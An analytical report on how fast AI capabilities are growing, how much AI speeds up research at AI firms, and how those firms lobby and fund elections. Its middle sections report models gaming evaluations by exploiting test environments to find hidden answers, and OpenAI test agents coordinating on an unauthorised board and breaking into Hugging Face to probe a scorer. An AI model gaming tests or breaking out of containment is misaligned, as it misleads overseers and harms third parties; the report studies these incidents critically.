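Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises METR's figures for the best public models in February and March 2026 as about 12 hours at 50 per cent success and about 1.5 hours at 80 per cent. These two figures imply a success curve with a slope, β, of two thirds. A model on that curve would finish a 24-hour task 39 per cent of the time and a 96-hour task 20 per cent of the time. The longest task it could finish 99 per cent of the time would take a person about 44 seconds. The curve may not hold that far from its middle, but a 12-hour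 horizon still doesn't mean that a model can replace someone for 12 hours, because it would fail at about half of the tasks of that length.

The horizon has still grown very fast. METR measured it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Some of the older figures predate a March 2026 correction that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every four and a half months. METR's original paper had found a doubling time of seven months for the period since 2019. In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80 per cent horizon.

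METR estimated an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at "at least 16 hours", and it calls anything above that unreliable on the same set of tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR can no longer tell from the data where it would start to fail. The 12-hour estimate was already imprecise, with an interval from 5 to 61 hours.

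Models also cheat on these tests. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. The model exploited faults in the test environment to uncover hidden tests and expected answers. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR chose to count those runs.

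METR rebuilt the measure in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the update on this work, also states in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

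A computer can check whether a program runs, so developers can train models on millions of programming problems. They can't easily train models to choose research directions this way, because nobody knows for months whether a choice was good. Forecasts of very rapid progress depend on how far gains on tasks like programming carry over to tasks like choosing research directions.

### Indexes and new benchmarks

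Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Capabilities Index, without using human timing. The scale puts the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. OpenAI's best model of May 2024 scores 128.8 (interval 124.2 to 130.7), and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 134.3 (interval 129.9 to 138.7). These intervals overlap, so a single step up the index may be noise. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 in September 2026 is too much higher to be explained that way.

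Index points are arbitrary units, but they can show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

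AI models look less capable on new benchmarks. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test, developed for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that covers fields such as chip design, law, biology and AI self-improvement. The best model scored 12 per cent. That score alone is weak evidence of how useful the model is, because a test's designers choose how hard to make it. The test will become useful later, when it shows how fast scores are rising.

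Firms publish their own comparisons at each launch. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it chose to publish one that put the model 5.5 percentage points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5 per cent of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. The gap may still be real.

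### AI that helps to build AI

Anthropic's own figures on automated research show that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's systems, Freedom Bunker reports. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

An eightfold increase in code should raise research output by less than eightfold, because writing code is only part of a researcher's job. In a simple economic model, research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does. If code has a weight of one half, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. With a weight of one third, output doubles, and with one fifth, it rises by a factor of 1.5. METR's Thomas Kwa tried several standard models of this kind and concluded that coding agents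 alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa 2026). He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Colleagues at METR disagree with him, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic defined the category, and its own models made the ratings. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend to forecast that Claude would lead the firm's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of such self-assessment is a weak basis for a forecast that far ahead.

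OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. A person still had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

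### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team interviewed about 15 employees and had access to benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys and the firm's spending on AI agents. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

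Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the central calculation, which shows that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed around 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

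The estimated acceleration varies a good deal with the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included models from other firms. The 1.4 figure suggests that part of the doubling is specific to Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline years, which would inflate the ratio. If the index normally rises by 12 points a year, rose by 10 in the baseline years and now rises by 19, the acceleration is 1.6 and not 1.9.

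In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a far higher number, estimating that the firm's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents gave their answers little thought and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. METR had seen the problem in an earlier survey (METR, 2026), where respondents put the median change in their speed at 3 times but the change in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew of earlier research on the gap between perceived and actual productivity, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

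An experiment would be better than a poll. METR had been timing software developers on tasks with and without AI, but in February it reported that more and more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). The developers who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the study probably understates AI's effect.

### Reasons to doubt the doubling

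Critics have raised two objections to the METR assessment, one of which concerns compute. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI and wrote in a personal capacity, accepts that training compute doesn't explain the acceleration but notes that AI firms have also enormously expanded inference compute, the computing power used to run models. This is only partly a rival explanation, because AI agents that write code or analyse experiments run on inference compute, so a firm that buys more of it gets more AI labour. The objection does show that money still limits the process. If Anthropic couldn't afford more computing power, the acceleration might stop.

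He also questions what kind of self-improvement METR found. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make a better version of it, much as smiths used iron tools to make more iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and builds its successor alone. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people did most of the specifying. METR's interviews support him, since staff said that AI mainly assists researchers, with only some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

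In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam challenges the time horizon itself, using data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. Real work is messier than the tests, and the tasks that models can handle in it are much shorter. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. It also fell behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Zvi instead concludes from METR's findings that progress is several months ahead of that scenario.

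METR and Naam can reach such different conclusions because they look at different work. METR's index covers problems with clear answers, which Naam thinks make progress look faster than it is. Naam's evidence covers the working day at two firms. It leaves out Anthropic, where METR found the doubling, because Anthropic has not published comparably detailed data. METR's November results on judgment somewhat support Naam's view, but they don't refute the doubling, since a firm could double its pace on checkable problems and still depend on people for everything else.

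### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

In August 2026, Anthropic claimed a smaller effect of AI on its research in public than in private. We would expect the opposite if warnings about self-improvement were mainly marketing. The public version of its risk report put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

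The difference is small, but Anthropic had a reason to stay under the line. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets itself, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had written that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

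Other estimates rose through the autumn. The document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Shortly before its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration. A firm selling shares has a motive to make its progress look fast, so the later numbers deserve more suspicion than the August one. But the highest estimate came from METR, whose team had no shares to sell and, according to Zvi, had not expected substantial acceleration either.

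### Amodei on full self-improvement

In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their successors without human involvement. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that today's AI cannot do this but may be able to soon. He called it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". His claim is narrower than much of the coverage suggests. Mynavi News reports that he sees Anthropic's 14-day rule as a first step towards a speed limit that would give researchers time to study a model before it helps make the next one.

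Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", Freedom Bunker reports, though others at the frontier describe the situation in a different tone. Both descriptions fit METR's finding that research is faster but still directed by humans. The evidence so far points to partial automation, and full automation remains a forecast.

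### Who measured what

| Claim | Who measured it | Type of source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 80% of merged code | Anthropic | The firm | Counts code, not research |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI research | Anthropic | The firm | Anthropic's models made the ratings |
| OpenAI has a "research intern" | OpenAI | The firm | OpenAI wrote the definition |
| Horizons in real work grow slowly | OpenAI and Google; analysis by Naam | Firms' data, outside analyst | No comparable data from Anthropic |
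| Anthropic's pace has about doubled | METR | Invited evaluator, unpaid | Anthropic redacted most key evidence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol cheats more than other public models | METR | Invited evaluator, under a confidentiality agreement | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| The 80% horizon doubles in 4.2 months | UK AI Security Institute | Government institute | Relies on METR's horizons |
| The best public models of early 2026 had a 12-hour horizon | METR | Independent group | Too few long tasks |
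| Progress has accelerated | Epoch AI | Independent group | Benchmarks only |
| The best model scores 12% on GDPx | Kan and colleagues | Independent firm | Too new to show a trend |

The independent groups can show that public models have improved quickly, but every figure on what happens inside the firms depends on data that a firm chose to hand over. The terms of access vary. METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. A later section discusses METR's independence.

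### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skill broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers.

METR published a brief investigation on 26 August, the day OpenAI's technical report came out. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

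Some people in the industry think the incident was overplayed. Townhall quotes Akhil Verghese, founder of the AI software company Krazimo, who says the agents "did exactly what they were told to do" rather than rebelling. They were told to get the best result on a test, so they looked for the answers. Abhi Kumar, co-founder of Voice AI, blames the people who built a leaky test environment and then didn't monitor it.

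They are right that the incident gives no sign of rebellion or sentience and that OpenAI's containment failed. But nobody had told the agents to attack another company or set up a message board, and Verghese's account of what the agents were trying to do differs from METR's. Safety researchers worry about systems that pursue the goal they were given by means their makers would forbid, which doesn't require malice. An agent that breaks into a company to improve its test score is an example. METR had reported similar behaviour on a smaller scale two weeks before the attack, when it found GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting its test environment.

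Details in Townhall's article also conflict. It says OpenAI's engineers reportedly saw what was happening and let the test run, while Kumar says nobody was watching. OpenAI's dates fit Kumar's version better, since the firm took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents. Kumar also traces the trouble to a spreadsheet task with files the agent couldn't reach. That doesn't sound like a cybersecurity test, so he may have had another incident in mind.

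Amodei draws conclusions from the July attack that go well beyond what happened. He warned in September that within 6 to 12 months misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The attack shows that agents will coordinate to break into a real company without instructions, but not that they could survive for months against people trying to remove them.

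### Models that outsiders cannot see

AI firms use their best models internally before selling them, and sometimes never sell them. METR's assessment refers to three recent Anthropic models, code-named Model 2 to Model 4, that finished training between July and October 2026. None had been released when the report appeared on 5 November. The estimated acceleration is 1.9 times with the newest internal models included and about 1.7 times without them, so someone who follows only public releases can underestimate how fast the field is moving.

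In early 2026 METR judged that the firms' best internal models probably had an 80 per cent horizon of 3 to 4 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for the best public ones. That difference is 1 to 1.4 doublings, which at four months per doubling put the internal models roughly four to six months ahead. Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos fits that estimate.

A gap of fixed length also hides more progress as development speeds up. At twice the old pace, four months bring as much progress as eight months used to. Anthropic's pause on general releases could widen the gap, because its internal research continues. The pause may protect the public from misuse, but it leaves outsiders with older models to test.

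Outsiders also learn of incidents late, which makes AI look safer than it is. Google kept quiet about Gemini's break-ins from May to September, so someone judging the danger in August would have missed three real cases.

Firms can also have a safety reason for secrecy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions in METR's assessment. He called the redacted details commercially sensitive and said that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons may be sincere, and both favor redaction, so outsiders can't tell which one decided a given redaction. Zvi wants Congress to see METR's full report of about 100 pages, by subpoena if necessary, which would let elected officials check the conclusions without making the redacted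 details public.

### Is anyone hiding something far more advanced?

A lead of some months over public systems is well documented. Some people make the stronger claim that a firm or government secretly has a system years ahead of anything public, but it would be hard to hide all the chips, electricity and skilled people such a project would need.

A cluster of 100,000 AI chips needs 150 megawatts day and night if each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. That is about as much power as 125,000 American homes use. The cluster also needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and buildings that satellites can photograph. The chips come from a handful of suppliers, who would have to omit a very large customer from their accounts or disguise it to keep the cluster secret. So few people have trained a frontier model that their colleagues would notice if dozens of them disappeared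 from the field.

METR had access to some of the relevant records for Anthropic, including data on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. A secret project should have left a gap in these records. METR reported that Anthropic had models some months ahead of the public ones and that its research was moving at about twice its old pace, but it reported no system years ahead. However, Anthropic supplied the data itself, withheld some items as too sensitive and kept certain topics out of the interviews. METR saw scores for the unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models. Still, Anthropic would have had to falsify several kinds of record at once, in the weeks before it sold shares to the public, to hide a far more advanced system.

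The behaviour of the other firms also counts against a large hidden lead. Google released a series of Gemini 4 models that autumn, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with token prices 20 per cent below its predecessor's. Firms competing this hard over small advantages would have a strong reason to sell a system that was years ahead, or at least to show investors what it could do. They might hold it back if they thought it too dangerous, but they would still need chips and electricity to build it.

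The evidence is weakest for governments, since no outsider has inspected a state programme and published the results, as METR did at Anthropic. A small secret programme is hard to rule out, because a state could hide it inside a commercial data centre, where its chips and power use would look like any other customer's. That does not make a secret programme years ahead of the largest firms likely, because it would have to outdo them with a fraction of their computing power, or use so much that outsiders would probably notice.

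A government could more easily hold a commercial model with its restrictions removed than a model more advanced than the firms' own. OpenAI gave METR one such unrestricted version, a "railfree" copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, for its tests in June. A similar copy held by an intelligence agency would refuse far fewer requests than the public version.

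## What have AI firms asked governments to do?

Since 2023, AI firms have asked governments both for strict rules and for weak rules or none. OpenAI did both within fifteen months. It asked the US Senate in May 2023 to license powerful models, and in August 2024 it opposed a milder Californian bill. A firm that warned of danger to shut out rivals would lobby for strict rules, while one that mainly wanted freedom to build would ask for weak rules or none. A firm's actions when a particular bill is close to passing are better evidence of its aims than its general remarks about regulation.

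### Positions on particular laws

OpenAI and Mistral both sought lighter treatment under the European Union's AI Act. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before, arguing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought much heavier duties. When the report appeared, Altman had just spent weeks touring world capitals and calling for regulation. Mistral, a French developer, wanted an outright exemption, and two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed brought up its campaign independently of each other. Its lobbyist was Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry, who had since helped found the company.

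In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that Congress, not the states, should make such rules. Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Anthropic first asked Wiener to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After he amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

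OpenAI's argument has some merit. A developer sells the same model in every state, and complying with fifty different sets of rules could cost a lot without making anyone safer. But no comparable bill was close to passing Congress, so a firm that insisted on a federal law was in practice asking for no law for now.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was lighter and mostly about transparency. Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote in September 2025, when an endorsement could still affect the outcome, and OpenAI accepted it only afterwards. A firm risks very little by welcoming a law it can no longer stop, as both did that December when New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. They also repeated their calls for a federal law.

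OpenAI and Anthropic disagree most about federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the growing number of state AI bills. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill a few weeks later by 99 votes to 1. A year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI still wanted regulation only at the federal level, while Anthropic supported the laws in California and New York.

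| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk category | Signed the voluntary code on compliance in 2025, as did OpenAI and Google | Mistral sought an exemption; Meta refused to sign the code |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Opposed | Asked for weaker enforcement, then gave qualified support | Google and Meta opposed; Musk in favour |
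| California SB 53 (2025) | Accepted it after it passed | Endorsed it before the vote | No other major AI company publicly supported it |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Expressed support at signing | Expressed support at signing | Donors close to OpenAI later paid to defeat its author |
| Federal preemption | In favour | Opposed the 2025 moratorium | Andreessen Horowitz's founders fund candidates who want one national approach |

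The large developers did not agree to support any of these measures, which a cartel of established firms trying to keep out newcomers would have had to do.

### Public support and private lobbying

Wei and colleagues, citing press reports, write that many firms that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They also interviewed 17 experts about how industry influences policy. The most common answer after agenda-setting was advocacy, which 13 experts named. It includes dinners, private meetings and briefings as well as formal lobbying. One expert said elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. Ten experts named academic capture. University researchers often need a company's computing power to study large models, and this can tilt their work towards questions useful to the company.

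The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels and asked which mattered most at the time. The counts therefore record which channels came to mind for a small group of people and don't measure how much each channel changed policy.

In the interviews, agenda-setting mostly meant arguing for less regulation. Company representatives told policymakers that rules would make America lose the race with China, or that open-source models drove growth. They also pressed for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on general-purpose models. If a hospital uses a chatbot to decide which patients to see first, a rule on uses applies to the hospital and may not apply to the firm that built the chatbot. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they know more than anyone else, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own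 statistics.

Only three interviewees discussed firms using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers' products were not yet commercially successful, so the developers had little to protect. An economist said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars. The first reason no longer holds after Anthropic's share sale, but rising training costs have strengthened the second.

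The former staffer described a third possibility, in which a large company asks legislators to turn its existing practices into law. The company then has no new expenses, but its competitors have to pay to comply. Such a law would fit both models of capture.

Industry does most of the lobbying on AI. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. In Brussels, industry accounted for 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year. The AI developers spent little at first. OpenAI disclosed $260,000 of federal lobbying for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million on lobbying across all subjects in 2024.

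These filings list the amounts and the topics but not what the lobbyists asked for. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and other interviewees thought the largest members had the most control over those associations. A firm can therefore endorse a bill while an association it helps fund lobbies against the bill.

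Written comments on proposed federal rules are easier to study, because most are public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate. This doesn't fit the theory that firms capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, which suggests that companies leave legal argument to the associations.

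Tran and colleagues conclude that industry probably does not capture regulators through comments alone. But they counted citations and did not examine what each commenter wanted or whether the agency agreed. A company whose executives can meet officials in person also has less need to put its best evidence in a public file.

### The reasons firms give

If firms used fear of catastrophe to win favourable rules, that fear should appear among the reasons they give. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, provides a partial test. The study lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to bribery, and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. In 49 of the articles, it also found arguments that people used to justify these practices. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15) and then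 appeals to the national interest, which include fear of losing an AI race.

None of the 27 mechanisms or 11 recurring arguments is an appeal to catastrophic risk. The closest mechanisms are "hyping technologies" (claiming abilities without evidence) and "ethics washing" (posing as a guardian of safety without doing much about it). Another item on the list, playing down risks and harms, is the opposite of what critics of AI safety allege.

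The team could have recorded appeals to catastrophe, because its members wrote down each argument in their own words and grouped the arguments afterwards. They were also likely to find some, since 26 of the 75 articles they took from Reuters came from the months around Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, when talk of extinction was at its height. But they recorded only arguments that served what they considered capture, and they may not have counted it as capture when a firm cited extinction to ask for stricter rules. The study is therefore good evidence that firms resist regulation by talking about innovation and red tape, but weak evidence about how they argue when they want more regulation.

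The counts are rough. Two people read each article separately, and before discussing their differences they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. The results also depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles the researchers had collected from their own discussions of the subject, but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles.

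Birhane and colleagues also define capture broadly. The most frequent mechanisms they found include ignoring existing laws and relying on strained interpretations of them, for instance on copyright and privacy. But a firm that breaks copyright law hasn't captured a regulator by doing so. The researchers state that they do not measure how much capture occurs, so their numbers don't fully support their conclusion that policymakers should treat it as an emergency.

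Testimony to Congress shows a similar preference for light rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses repeatedly argued that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American firms must stay ahead of China. Nvidia's William Dally said that the genie was out of the bottle, and IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted "precision regulation" of particular uses instead of the technology itself. Senators often adopted the witnesses' ideas. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared AI to a gold rush and did not expect a pause.

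In his testimony to Congress, Altman asked for licensing, but he also asked that any new law leave room for smaller companies, open-source models and researchers working at a small scale. Leach reads this second request as rhetoric that helps large firms by invoking small ones. It may have been, but if Altman wanted licensing to keep out start-ups, the request worked against that aim.

Leach doesn't report how often each idea came up, so the study can't show that witnesses talked more about benefits than about dangers. People outside industry also believed in huge benefits. The largest figure came from Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, who valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. He had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

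The firms' own publications do discuss catastrophic risk. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the 25 that a search engine ranked highest for each firm. Anthropic wrote about terrorists or states using AI to make biological weapons. Google described models that notice a conflict between their goals and their instructions and deliberately bypass the safeguards.

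The same firms asked for narrow rules. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible", because burdensome or illogical rules would discredit the ones needed to prevent a catastrophe. Google advised governments to change liability law only after thorough research showed that existing law had failed. De and colleagues found that the firms said they shared responsibility for safety with users, governments and civil society, but rarely made clear who would answer for actual harm.

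In these documents, which date from July 2025 or earlier, warnings of catastrophe come with requests for limited regulation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms exaggerate danger to get strict rules that crush their rivals. It fits better with the former staffer's suggestion that firms want to make their own practices the legal standard. Anthropic already has a written policy on catastrophic risk and staff to carry it out, so a law that required exactly that would force it to change little. Tran and colleagues cite Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* on another risk, that technical claims about safety will steer oversight towards voluntary standards.

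### Money in the 2026 elections

In early 2024, experts in only four of the interviews singled out donations and gifts as an important channel, and one other expert expected them to become one. By the midterm elections of November 2026, donations had become an important channel. Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, had put more than $110 million into the campaign on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation.

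The super PAC Leading the Future wants light AI rules and a single national approach. In February, the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the group's donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Andreessen Horowitz owns a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI says it is independent of the super PAC, although its head of global policy reportedly helped conceive the group. The OpenAI-linked donations came from Brockman and his wife rather than the company, so they are only indirect evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

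Public First supports stricter oversight. Anthropic pledged $20 million to it in February, and later in the year Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that half of the $80 million raised came from Anthropic. That $40 million is more than fifty times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2024. Some of the other donors are anonymous.

| | Leading the Future | Groups for stricter rules |
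|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million (Public First) |
| Spent on federal candidates by 20 October | about $34 million | about $39 million |
| Total reported after the election | at least $54 million | over $63 million (Public First's own figure) |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 (Public First) |

The October figures come from CNBC's reporting on election filings, relayed in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The final totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The two sides spent similar amounts on congressional races, but Meta had also announced $65 million for state-level contests through two of its own super PACs. For comparison, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million, and Musk spent more than $445 million.

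The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future's network spent $8.3 million to stop him. A committee that Anthropic backed spent about $15 million to help him, but he lost, 35 per cent to 39. OpenAI had welcomed the RAISE Act six months earlier, yet the company's president was among the largest donors to the campaign against Bores. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tech regulation, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators away from AI safety. The outcome could have that effect, though future sponsors of such bills now also know that Leading the Future's opponents will pay to defend them.

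Leading the Future's higher success rate mostly reflects its choice of candidates, since many of them held safe seats. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites WIRED as reporting that most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after the network spent $877,000 on his opponent. He blames the money, but advertising alone rarely produces a margin that large. Public First helped to elect Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, to the House of Representatives.

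Much of the advertising never mentioned AI. Leading the Future planned from the start to talk about the economy and immigration, and the advertisements on both sides resembled those of any other campaign. The network had good reason to avoid the subject, since 52 per cent of registered voters in a CNBC poll wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress had passed rules, and 32 per cent did not. Voters who saw the advertisements were often not choosing between two approaches to AI, and many would not have known that AI was the reason the advertisements were being run.

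### Weak rules or strict ones?

Most of the record up to August 2026 fits the broader, later model of capture, in which industry tries to weaken or prevent rules. OpenAI and Mistral sought lighter treatment under the AI Act, three of the largest developers opposed SB 1047, trade associations fought regulation in general, and Leading the Future's donors funded candidates who wanted less of it. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had feared this kind of influence. Most of these were only attempts at capture, and even Newsom's veto of SB 1047 counts as capture only if the opponents' influence caused it and the bill would have served the public.

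The evidence is biased toward open disputes. A fight over a bill produces letters, headlines and campaign spending, but if every large firm quietly agreed on a rule that kept newcomers out, journalists and researchers would have much less to find. The open quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI's backers makes such an agreement unlikely in this period, but smaller favours in the details of a law could easily go unnoticed.

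Anthropic is the main exception. It supported state laws when its largest competitors did not, and it spent heavily on candidates who wanted more of them. Free-market critics can fairly say that Stigler's theory predicts this. But Anthropic also asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047 and for "surgical" regulation, which a firm wouldn't do if it wanted the heaviest possible burden on the industry. The size of its donations doesn't reveal its motive, because forty million dollars is about 0.05 per cent of what it raised in its share sale. It could afford that whether it wanted protection from competitors or believed its own warnings.

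OpenAI's position changed more than Anthropic's in September 2026. OpenAI now wanted binding rules and backed some Californian bills that it had once lobbied against. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the New York Times reported that Brockman also backed out of a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future's network that month. The network continued without the donation, and on 16 September, a week after OpenAI's statement, it announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates.

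OpenAI continued to prefer a federal law, so the September request could still lead to weaker rules. For example, a state might require AI firms to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. If Congress then passed a law that required only the incident reports and displaced the state's law, the firms would have the binding rule they asked for but fewer duties than before.

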